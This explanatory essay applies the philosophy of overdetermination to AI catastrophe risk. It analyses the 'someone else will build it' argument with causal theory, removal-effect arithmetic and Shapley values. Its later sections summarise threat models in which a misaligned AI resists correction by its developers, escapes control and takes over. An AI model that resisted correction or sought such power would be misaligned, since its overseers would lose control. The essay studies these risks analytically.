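# Overdetermination and redundant causes in AI catastrophe

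## What does it mean for a catastrophe to have several sufficient causes?

An outcome is overdetermined when two or more causes are present and each would be enough to produce it, so removing only one does not prevent it. This idea from the philosophy of causation is relevant to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies and governments are building highly capable systems at once, and many people might want to misuse one. Suppose such a system could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control over events. If one developer stops out of caution, somebody else's system may still cause the catastrophe. Developers have used this argument as a reason to build, saying "if we don't build it, someone else will".

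Sam Altman made a version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that he had been wondering whether anything could keep people from building AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that night that it was "probably worth a conversation". OpenAI launched that December with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

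Musk's lawyers quote Altman's email in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) but omit the word "anyway". That word matters most for the present question because it means that AI will arrive whatever Altman and Musk decide. Without it, the email is only a proposal to beat Google.

### Sufficient causes and their parts

A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together are enough to produce an outcome. Each condition is a component cause, which is not enough without the others. In *Overdetermining Causes*, the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer (2003) mentions the example of a match that lights only if someone strikes it and there is oxygen.

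Suppose an AI system can break into computer networks, earn money and copy itself. Training has left it with an aim its developer never intended, and nobody manages to shut it down once it starts to pursue that aim. The capability, the unintended aim and the failure to stop the system together make up one sufficient cause. If any one of the three were missing, the catastrophe would not happen by this route. Misuse has the same form. A person who wants to release a pathogen, a model able to guide the work and a supplier who does not check orders might together be enough.

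A developer is never a sufficient cause on its own, because it supplies only some of the components and the rest of the world supplies the others. Two sufficient causes can share a component. If companies A and B each train a flawed system, and nobody has a way to cut the power to a runaway data center, then stopping A leaves B's sufficient cause intact, while building the missing cut-off removes a component of both. A catastrophe can therefore be overdetermined with respect to developers and still depend on the absence of a single safeguard. Overdetermination is always relative to the factor one imagines removing, so an overdetermined catastrophe is not necessarily inevitable.

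### Two rocks and a window

Philosophers distinguish the possible causal structures with a stock example in which two people, Billy and Suzy, throw rocks at a window. In Sara Bernstein's *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, the shattering is overdetermined because both rocks hit the glass at the same time and speed, each hard enough to shatter it alone. If the glass were so thick that only both rocks together could break it, the throws would be joint causes, each necessary in the circumstances.

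In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before another can. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, separates two kinds. In late preemption Billy's rock shatters the window and Suzy's flies through the space where the glass used to be. In early preemption Suzy sees Billy throw and keeps hold of her rock, though she would have thrown it if he had not. Either way Suzy is a backup cause. With two developers in place of the throwers, the cases look like this:

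| Structure | With developers A and B | If A had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | A's system can plan an attack and B's controls the machines that the attack needs; neither is enough alone | No catastrophe |
| Overdetermination | Flawed systems from A and B escape control in the same week, and either would be enough | The same catastrophe at the same time |
| Late preemption | A's system causes the catastrophe while B's, already running with a similar flaw, is a few months from doing so | A catastrophe a few months later |
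| Early preemption | B has shelved its project because A is ahead, and would revive it if A stopped | A catastrophe once B has caught up |

Most talk of "someone else" concerns the last two rows, where much depends on how ready the backup is. Bernstein imagines a remote-controlled rock that lies on the ground, tracks Billy's throw and can leap up in time to break the window at the same moment his rock would have. That backup makes Billy's restraint pointless. An ordinary second thrower is less reliable. If Suzy throws two moments after Billy, no second rock is in the air until then. A rival developer that lacks the chips or staff to build a dangerous system may become a backup but is not one yet, like Suzy before she throws.

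Overdetermination in the strict sense, with both systems failing in the same week, need not be a coincidence. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, in a debate over how minds cause behavior, questioned whether the two rocks were too much of a coincidence to take seriously. Schaffer grants that two independent rocks rarely arrive together, but points out that overdetermination is common when something ties the causes together. When a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, part of the hammer-head would have been enough, and the parts land together because they are one piece of metal. AI developers are tied together more loosely. They buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so two of them could well reach the same capability, with the same flaw, at nearly the same time.

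### Did either rock break the window?

The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the notation Schaffer uses, an event c causes an event e if and only if

∼O(c) > ∼O(e)

where O means "occurs", ∼ means "not" and > stands for "if that had been so, this would have been so". Apply it to the overdetermined window. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would still have shattered the glass, so Suzy's throw fails the test. Billy's fails for the same reason. The window lies in pieces, two people threw rocks at it, and by the test neither of them broke it. Only the pair of throws passes, since with no rocks at all the glass would be whole.

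Preemption is a bigger problem for the counterfactual test. Suppose Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a window, and Billy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy clearly broke the window, but Suzy's rock would have broken it if he hadn't thrown his. David Lewis, who had long defended counterfactual analyses of causation, writes in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that the simplest one obviously "breaks down" in such cases.

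Lewis handled early preemption by looking for a chain of dependence instead of a single link. Once Suzy has put her rock down, the shattering depends on Billy's rock in flight, and the rock in flight depends on his throw, so his throw is a cause. This is useful in practice because it shows that whether the outcome depends on one actor can change with time. If A stops while B can still revive its project, B takes over, but once B has dispersed its team and sold its computers, there may be nobody ready to replace A. No such chain exists in late preemption or overdetermination, so Lewis needed a different theory.

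Another way to rescue the test is to describe the outcome very exactly. Two rocks shatter a window a little more forcefully than one, so that precise shattering needed both, and the case becomes one of joint causation. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that all supposed cases of overdetermination can be resolved this way. Schaffer replies that the same standard would make almost everything a cause, since even a hound baying in the distance makes some tiny difference to exactly how a murder happens. Still, the choice of description matters for AI. A developer who stops may prevent "human extinction in March 2031" while leaving "human extinction" as likely as ever, and that matters a great deal to anyone who would live longer as a result.

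Schaffer holds that each rock is a cause of the shattering, and offers four arguments.

The first concerns what causes are for. People use them to predict, explain and alter effects, and to justify blame. Someone who knows only that Suzy threw an accurate, forceful rock can predict a broken window, and can explain one afterwards. If she had thrown faster, the glass would have broken sooner. A judge would also reject her plea that Billy's rock was on its way too. According to a passage by A. M. Honoré that Schaffer quotes, the law requires separate proof of each party's responsibility unless they acted in concert.

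An unbroken physical process also runs from each throw to the glass. In cases of preemption, this distinguishes the rock that breaks the glass from the backup, whose process is cut short. If an unbroken process makes Billy's rock a cause when it arrives first, it should make both rocks causes when they arrive together.

The third argument is a dilemma for anyone who thinks that only the pair is a cause. If neither rock does anything on its own, nothing explains how the pair can break the window. If each rock does contribute something, its contribution was enough to break the window, so each rock is also a cause.

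Schaffer's last argument explains why the opposite view can seem right. The same facts make us think of nine killers when the topic is nine riflemen, and of a single killer when the topic is a firing squad.

J. L. Mackie, Lewis in his work of the 1980s, and D. H. Mellor instead took the pair of rocks to be the cause, and neither rock individually. (On Schaffer's reading, Lewis's later theory, in which causation depends on whether changes in the timing and manner of one event would alter another, implies that each rock is a cause.) Mellor's reason matters most here. He argued that a cause must raise the probability of its effect. With Billy's rock already on course, the probability of a broken window is 1, so Suzy's throw cannot raise it.

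Schaffer replies with a case of preemption. A vandal with a weak arm throws a rock at a window, which discourages a second vandal, who has a stronger arm but weaker nerves, from throwing. The window is then less likely to break, but the first vandal's rock breaks it anyway. He plainly caused the break, even though his throw lowered the chance of it. This seems to be a decisive objection to Mellor's account of causation.

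But Schaffer claims that an overdetermining rock plays every role of a cause except one, because the particular throw makes no difference to the expected result. That role is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to throw to break the window or hold back to save it. So one can agree with Schaffer about causes and still agree with Mellor that the second rock changed nothing.

Whether something caused a catastrophe and whether removing it would have helped are therefore separate questions that can have different answers. The first depends on the process that led from the act to the outcome, while the second also depends on every other process that was ready to produce that outcome. If flawed systems from A and B wreck the world in the same week, A caused a catastrophe that would have happened without it. A's engineers can't cite B to deny that they caused anything, but it would also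 be a mistake for their critics to infer from the damage that stopping A would have saved anyone. Outside the window example, the second question also rarely has a definite yes-or-no answer, because nobody knows for certain what a rival would do. The answer is instead a removal effect, which is the fall in the probability of catastrophe when one actor or cause is taken away.

### The argument, premise by premise

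"If we don't build it, someone else will" is an answer to the question about removal. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. If I do not build it, another actor will.
2. That actor will build it about as soon as I would have.
3. What they build will do as much harm as mine.
4. They will do so whatever I do; my stopping would not lead anyone else to hold back.
5. So my stopping makes no difference.
6. So I may go ahead.

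The slogan states only the first premise, which is not enough to establish the fifth. If the other actor needs three more years, stopping delays the catastrophe by three years. If the other actor is more careful, stopping reduces the harm. If others are watching and would slow down too, stopping may have effects beyond removing one developer. All four premises have to hold at once, so being confident in each does not justify being as confident in all four together. Someone who gave each a 90 percent chance, and thought them independent, should give the four together about 66 percent.

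The step from 5 to 6 is different in kind because it relies on a moral principle that needs its own defense, roughly that an act is permissible if it makes no difference.

### "Better us than them"

In his email, Altman made a variant of this argument. He accepted that AI would come anyway, but said it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. If that is right, it matters who builds it, and premise 3 is false. In this variant, someone else will build AI and do it worse, so stopping makes things worse. People often use the two versions together, but they contradict each other at premise 5, because restraint is useless in the plain version and harmful in the variant, which makes building close to a duty.

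Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, openly holds the variant. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the company's work as "a calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that rivals "would simply keep going", given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement.

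Yet on Amodei's view, the rivals' timing depends partly on policy. He wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could delay those countries by a few years at most, and to use that time to build AI more carefully.

Governments hear the same argument about other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. It said a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Wu's announcement is fair evidence for premise 1, but much weaker evidence that Alibaba would get there about as soon, and no evidence that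 the result would be worse.

The variant depends on premise 1 as heavily as the plain version does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if China is not planning to quickly build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks), nobody else urgently needs to build it. A rival's victory is also much less frightening if it would not bring lasting dominance over everyone else.

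Unlike the plain argument, "better us than them" also requires that our building take the place of theirs. The weak-armed vandal made the window safer only because the strong-armed one put down his rock. If both had thrown, his joining in would not have made the window any safer. Altman's reasoning led to the founding of OpenAI, but Google kept building AI.

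## How much risk goes away when one cause is removed?

"So my stopping makes no difference" is a claim about the size of a removal effect, and elementary probability is enough to show when that effect is close to zero. The probabilities given to developers in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

### Five developers with the same odds

Suppose that N developers each build a powerful AI system, and that each system has a probability p of being enough to cause a catastrophe, given whatever safeguards the rest of the world has in place. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that finding out that A's system is dangerous would tell us nothing about B's. The world escapes only if every system turns out to be harmless. One system is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, so

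total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one developer drops out and the others carry on exactly as before, the total becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). Subtracting this from the first total gives

removal effect = p(1 − p)^(N−1)

Here p is the chance that this developer's system is catastrophic, and (1 − p)^(N−1) is the chance that nobody else's is. Stopping the developer prevents a catastrophe only when both are true. (The formula gives no credit for delay, which may be worth a lot.)

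With five developers, the numbers come out like this:

| Risk from each developer | Total risk | Total after one exit | Removal effect | One developer's effect as a fraction of the total | The five fractions added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 points | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 8.2 points | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 0.009 points | 0.00009 | 0.0005 |

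The removal effect grows with p at first and then falls. Its slope is (1 − p)^(N−2) × (1 − Np), which is positive until p reaches 1/N and negative after that. With five developers, the effect therefore peaks at p = 20 percent, where on average one of the five systems would be catastrophic. The peak is lower when there are more developers. One exit can remove at most 25 percentage points of risk with two developers and at most 3.9 with ten.

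At p = 2 percent, a developer that stops removes 1.8 of the 2 percentage points of risk from its system. At p = 90 percent, stopping removes almost no risk, even though the developer's own system was very likely to cause a catastrophe. In general, the share of a developer's own risk that disappears when it stops equals the chance that all its rivals' systems are harmless. With four rivals, that share falls below 1 percent only if each rival's system has a more than 68 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

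An optimist who thinks that each system carries a risk of a few percent therefore has to accept that removing a developer would remove most of the risk it adds, as long as no one replaces it. If an equally dangerous newcomer replaces it, N is back to five and the removal effect is zero at any p. So to defend premise 5, the optimist needs to show that the developer would be replaced, not just that it has rivals.

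A large enough number of developers can have the same effect as a high p. With 100 developers at 5 percent each, the total risk is 99.4 percent, and if one leaves, the total falls by less than 1 percent of that developer's own 5 percent risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between development teams and finds a similar effect. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one cuts corners on safety, and that team then wins.

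*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the phrase "global Russian roulette" for a race in which several powers each accept some risk of losing control. The comparison fits, except that in this version a shot from any player's gun kills everyone. If five players each fire once, with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, the total risk is about 60 percent, and one player quitting lowers it by about 8 points.

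The N causes can also be kinds of risk instead of developers, each with its own p. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, one of which is a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that behave just as their users intend. Solving technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would remove only one of these risks, and the same formula gives the value of solving it.

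### Why the fractions do not add up to one

The last two columns of the table use the attributable fraction, a measure from epidemiology. It is the removal effect divided by the total risk. For a disease, it is the share of cases that would not have occurred without some exposure, such as smoking. At p = 20 percent, each developer's fraction is 8.2/67.2, or about 12 percent. The five fractions add up to 61 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the risk not attributed to any single developer.

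The remaining risk comes from catastrophes with more than one source. The five fractions add up to the probability that exactly one system was catastrophic, given that at least one was. At p = 2 percent, 96 in 100 catastrophes have a single source, so removal effects account for nearly all the risk. At p = 90 percent, only about one in 2,200 does, so in almost every catastrophe, any one of the developers could truthfully say that it would have happened without their system.

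Removing all five developers takes the risk to zero, whatever their separate attributable fractions add up to. These fractions don't divide the risk into shares, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the developers account for only 0.05 percent of the danger and that something else must explain the rest. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same error in breast cancer research, where people took an attributable fraction of about 25 percent for the main risk factors to mean that 75 percent of the disease had no known cause.

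The opposite error can arise when causes are components of a single sufficient cause, meaning that they produce the outcome only together. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) points out that the fractions of lung cancer attributable to smoking and to asbestos can sum to more than one, because some cases need both. *Educational note* credits Kenneth Rothman with introducing such combinations of component causes to epidemiology in 1976.

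*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows this kind of surplus in a model of three racing AI labs with two motives for speed. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the extra danger that its speed creates for the industry. Removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between the risk from racing and the risk under a common speed limit. Making each lab count all of the danger it creates, with the prize still in place, closes 61 percent. These add up to 152 percent because racing at full speed needs both motives, so removing either one closes most of the gap.

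If the fractions add up to well below one, the causes may be redundant, in which case removing one reduces the risk less than hoped. A sum well above one is a sign that the causes depend on each other, so removing whichever is easiest may be enough.

Schaffer's distinction between causing an outcome and making a difference to it also has a numerical counterpart. Greenland and Robins separate the excess fraction, the share of cases that would not have happened by a given date without the exposure, from the etiologic fraction, the share that the exposure helped cause. The fractions in the table are excess fractions. To show how far the two can differ, Greenland and Robins consider Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. Rabies killed all of them, so its etiologic fraction is one. But they would all have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so the excess fraction by that date is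 zero.

This gap can hide a real cause. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, imagine 100 people who lack a certain gene, each paired with a counterpart who has it and is otherwise identical. After 12 years, five people without the gene have liver cancer, and so do three of the counterparts. The missing gene seems to multiply the risk by about 1.7. But one of those three counterparts developed cancer from hepatitis C and alcohol, after the other member of the pair was already ill. Comparing each pair when its first member fell ill excludes that redundant case and gives a ratio of five to two, or 2.5, so including it had lowered the ratio by a third.

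A method that scores actors one at a time can fail to identify any of them as a cause. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure of how much each moving agent restricts the safe moves of others. When two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a stationary third agent, they leave it no way to avoid a collision. Each gets a score of zero because the other would have hit the third agent anyway. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends measuring group responsibility in such cases.

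### The last exit counts most

Each removal effect in the first table belongs to the first developer to leave. Later exits remove more, because fewer backups remain. These are the percentage points that each successive exit takes off the total:

| Risk from each developer | First exit | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 16 | 20 |
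| 90% | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9 | 90 |

Each exit removes 1/(1 − p) times as much risk as the one before it. When p is 2 percent, each exit removes only about 2 percent more than the last, so five separate decisions to stop each reduce risk by about the same amount in any order, and each is worth making even if nobody else stops. When p is 90 percent, each exit removes ten times as much risk as the last.

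Suppose five developers each have a system with an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, and four of them agree to stop while the fifth refuses. If p is 20 percent, the agreement reduces the total risk from 67 to 20 percent. If p is 90 percent, it reduces the risk only from 99.999 to 90 percent. The more dangerous one thinks each system is, the less a partial agreement achieves and the more it is worth spending to bring in the last holdout.

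The incentive to stop changes in the same way. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) studies threats that can come true only once, such as a company's bankruptcy, where each party's incentive to reduce the risk depends on what the others do. It works out when such a situation can tip, meaning that a change by some parties leads the rest to change too. Tipping is hard to start with five developers at p = 90 percent, because the first to leave gives up its business to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the other four have left, the last can remove 90 points. Each developer can avoid the problem by promising to stop if the other four do, since nobody then has to go first.

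Medical researchers use the term "sequential attributable fraction" for the additional share of cases prevented by removing one cause after others have already been removed. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, calculate these fractions for ten risk factors for stroke, including smoking, diet and high blood pressure. The fractions add up to the share of strokes that removing all ten factors would prevent, whatever the order of removal. But each factor's fraction depends on its place in the order, and for most purposes the order is arbitrary. The researchers therefore average over many orders. Ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders, so they use a random sample.

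### Dividing responsibility when no single exit matters

Averaging over orders is also a way to assign responsibility after a catastrophe, even when several systems were each enough to cause it and removing any one of them would not have prevented it.

In an American legal textbook example similar to the two rocks, two campers, Rosaria and Vincenzo, each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that a cause can fail the but-for test and still contribute to the harm. They measure that contribution with the Shapley value, a tool from cooperative game theory.

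To calculate it, we add the actors one at a time in some order and record how much each one adds to the outcome. We then average each actor's additions over all possible orders. If Rosaria's fire comes first, it burns the whole lodge and Vincenzo's adds nothing, and if his comes first, the reverse is true, so each gets one half.

For five developers at p = 90 percent, the first to arrive adds 90 percentage points of risk, the second adds 9, and so on down to 0.009 for the fifth. Each developer is equally likely to be in each position, so each one's Shapley share is a fifth of 99.999, or about 20 points. At p = 2 percent, the Shapley share is 1.92 points and the removal effect is 1.84, so it would hardly matter which one a court used.

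Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, explains why this average is appealing. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable actors get the same share, and an actor who never adds anything gets nothing. Only one formula has these properties and also meets a technical condition about combining separate games. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on the same properties to divide the risk of an extreme event among the individual actions of many interacting agents.

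The Shapley value also gives sensible results when several sufficient causes share a component. Sempere considers an organization that has a job to fill and three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organization gets 75 percent of the value of the work and each applicant about 8 percent. Similarly, if five developers were each certain to cause a catastrophe with chips from a single supplier, but could not cause one without them, the supplier's share would be five sixths and each developer's one thirtieth. The supplier's share is the largest because the supplier is the only one of the six whose withdrawal would prevent the catastrophe.

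Sempere also thinks that people should choose their actions by Shapley value, which goes too far. In one of his examples, ten people each replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which he sets at 10 million units. Each person's removal effect is therefore zero, but each person's Shapley value is a million units. If all ten go by the Shapley value, they will all hold back and there will be no damage. But if nine are going to publish regardless, the tenth prevents nothing by holding back. The Shapley value is a reasonable basis for dividing liability or deciding what each member owes to a joint agreement, but a developer acting alone needs to know its removal effect.

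The shares also depend on what counts as one actor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's share of the credit for a vaccination drive drops from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when he counts the government it works with as ten agencies instead of one. Likewise, if four of the five developers at p = 90 percent are in one country and the fifth is in another, the fifth's share is 20 points if each company counts as an actor and 45 if each country does, and a negotiator could argue for either figure.

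Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's "degree of responsibility" is a cruder measure but closer to what a negotiator needs. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, it depends on how many other things would have to change before removing a given cause would change the outcome. With five systems that are each certain to be catastrophic, that number is four, which is also the number of rivals a developer would have to persuade.

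### A flaw that every developer shares

Independence was a convenient assumption and probably a false one, because developers have so much in common. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the method they all use produces a catastrophic system no matter who applies it. If the method is sound, each of the five still has its own 2 percent chance of a catastrophic mistake. The total risk is then

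0.30 + 0.70 × 9.6% = 36.7%

and after one exit it is

0.30 + 0.70 × 7.8% = 35.4%

One developer's exit lowers the risk by 1.3 percentage points. After three more exits the risk is still 31.4 percent, and the fifth exit eliminates it. Fixing the method instead would lower the risk by 27 points, even with all five developers still at work.

Each company's system has a 31.4 percent chance of being catastrophic, but one company's exit would reduce the total risk by much less. Anyone who judges the value of stopping by how dangerous a company's own system looks will therefore overestimate it. If five developers each carried that same risk independently, the total would be 85 percent and one exit would remove 7 percentage points. A shared flaw creates less total risk than separate flaws of the same size because the catastrophic outcomes overlap in the same possible futures. That overlap also makes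 a single exit much less valuable.

Gatto and Campbell give an example from medicine in which everyone has been exposed to one cause of a disease, and each further condition is present in 40 percent of them. If the exposure needs one condition to cause the disease and a separate route to the disease needs two others, 6.4 percent of these people will complete both routes. If the two routes share a condition, 16 percent will.

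The shared flaw also gives the best case for a cautious developer to keep building. If work that only a frontier developer can do cut the chance of the flaw from 30 to 28 percent, total risk would fall by 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 points if the developer left. Staying and leaving break even when the work cuts the chance of the flaw by about one and a half points. The argument fails unless the work requires building frontier systems and rivals would adopt the results. It also assumes that the developer's presence does not speed up its rivals.

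### When rivals react

Removing one cause often changes the causes that remain, but this section has so far assumed that the other developers carry on as before when one is removed. Ferguson and colleagues note that a better diet prevents some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, so anyone who holds blood pressure fixed will misestimate the effect of diet. Competing developers presumably respond to each other at least as strongly as blood pressure responds to diet.

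If one careful developer has a 2 percent risk and four careless ones have 20 percent each, the total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.8^4, or 59.9 percent. The table shows what happens if the careful developer leaves.

| After the careful developer leaves | Total risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals do not react | 59.0% | −0.8 points |
| Each rival's risk rises to 21% | 61.0% | +1.2 points |
| Each rival's risk falls to 19% | 57.0% | −2.9 points |
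| A fifth careless developer takes its place | 67.2% | +7.4 points |

Leaving directly reduces the total risk only a tiny amount, partly because this developer was careful and partly because the others are likely to cause a catastrophe without it. If one of the careless developers left instead, the total would fall by 10 points. A small reaction from the other developers can therefore outweigh the reduction from the careful developer leaving. The two effects cancel out when each of the other four developers' risk is 20.4 percent, so if leaving makes each of them half a percentage point more dangerous, it does more harm than good.

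Rivals' reactions can also strengthen the case for restraint. If the careful developer's exit makes each rival one point safer, the effect is more than three times as large as it would be if rivals didn't react. So two people can agree on every probability in the first row and still disagree about whether a careful developer should stop, only because they expect rivals to react differently.

Theory doesn't settle how rivals would react either. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes an influential model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which a firm that cuts safety to get ahead encourages its competitors to do the same. By that logic, a firm that stops doing so might lead its competitors to cut less. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each lab would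 be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is a prize three times that value. Gan happens to set the prize exactly there, so rivals don't react to a small slowdown.

A large cut by one lab leads its rivals to cut back too. When one lab reduces the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 percent to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. The same figures imply a probability of about 61 percent if the rivals had not reacted, so roughly 14 of the 18 points come from the lab's own restraint and 4 from its rivals' response.

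If a rule bound all three labs to the same low share, the probability would be 6 percent. One lab therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction that all three achieve together, a little less than a third, even with its rivals' help. Gan takes the starting figure of 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The common rule is close to a halt, because labs would spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research. A transition that takes 18 months at full speed would take 69 months.

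## Would any developer's system be enough to cause a catastrophe?

Premise 3 of the argument is "What they build will do as much harm as mine." The people who defend it most firmly want nobody to build at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if any group, however good its intentions, builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, every human will die. Dario Amodei holds nearly the opposite view, that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI.

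### Why the builder might not matter

The book's case starts from how developers make AI. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure nudges the numbers until the outputs score well. Engineers do not write a modern model's behavior line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as grown rather than crafted. Nobody can reliably read the system's aims off the numbers. The scores don't identify the aims either, because they depend on what the system does, and many different aims could produce the same behavior.

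Their analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favored people who ate energy-rich food, which gave us a taste for sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Few observers of early humans would have predicted that. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that only accompanied helpfulness during training, and a powerful enough AI could pursue it in a form that excludes people.

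If a weak system has the wrong aim, its developer can correct the aim. A system far more capable than people could prevent the correction, so its developer has to get the aim right beforehand, without having tested the system in a situation where it could defeat people. Yudkowsky and Soares think no company knows enough to do this.

They also expect AI to become dangerously capable soon after it can do science and engineering as well as people. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) points out that engineers can deliberately optimize an AI for mathematics or engineering, whereas evolution never optimized the brain for either, and that software improves with more computing power. It adds that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to outperform people.

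None of these steps is specific to one company. Every frontier developer trains large networks in roughly this way, so if the argument is right, each is developing a system that would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If there is a 90 percent chance that the shared method is fatal whoever uses it, and each of five developers otherwise adds its own 2 percent risk, one developer's exit would lower the total risk only from 91.0 to 90.8 percent. The exit might still delay a catastrophe.

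Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international halt, with monitoring of any large collection of AI chips, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They accept premise 3 but do not accept that it is permissible for a developer to go ahead. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does build it has an even greater responsibility to try to change the circumstances.

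### Many ways to fail

Soares (2022) also argues, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, that catastrophe could happen in many ways. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He says survival would require a long chain of unlikely events, in reply to people who often told him that he must be imagining such a chain leading to disaster.

Soares lists many things that have to go right. A leading organization needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, which probably means either years without a capable rival or rivals that are all very cautious. Its researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under pressure to launch, and nobody can leak the technology. His estimate excludes misuse.

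Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes different ways in which an AI might become dangerously capable or gain the freedom to act. The scenarios are "disjunctive" because any one of them could lead to catastrophe. Sotala was responding to a literature that mostly described one scenario, in which a research group builds a superintelligence that escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he warns against concentrating on that or any other single scenario.

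Having many routes to catastrophe is a different kind of redundancy from having many developers. If each system can go wrong in several ways, each is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The more dangerous the rivals' systems are, the less one developer reduces the risk by leaving.

However, a long list can inflate the risk if its items are treated as independent. Suppose that ten things must go right and each has a 70 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 2.8 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that the world's institutions are competent. If they are, all ten things go right, and if they aren't, each has only a 40 percent chance. Each item still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten go right is now 50 percent, and adding another twenty items of the same kind would hardly change it.

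Soares raises this objection himself and concedes most of it. He writes that the problems are correlated, and that however many he lists, the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. He thinks he is probably right, and cites how the American government obstructed private testing early in the COVID pandemic. His figure of 90 percent therefore depends much more on one pessimistic judgment about institutions than on the number of items. He also admits that some items can substitute for each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

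A commenter called titotal pointed out a different kind of gap. The essay assumes, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied with an analogy to the board game Go. Only a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program, and a later program took about 72 hours to learn to surpass 2,500 years of human play. Bensinger grants that this is a hint, not proof. The hint is fairly weak, because a Go program can play millions of practice games against itself at no risk, while an AI trying to take over the world would have little chance to practice.

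Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, lists four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage, but notes that they can overlap, since an AI that had gradually gathered power might then find a way to make a sudden leap. Adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice.

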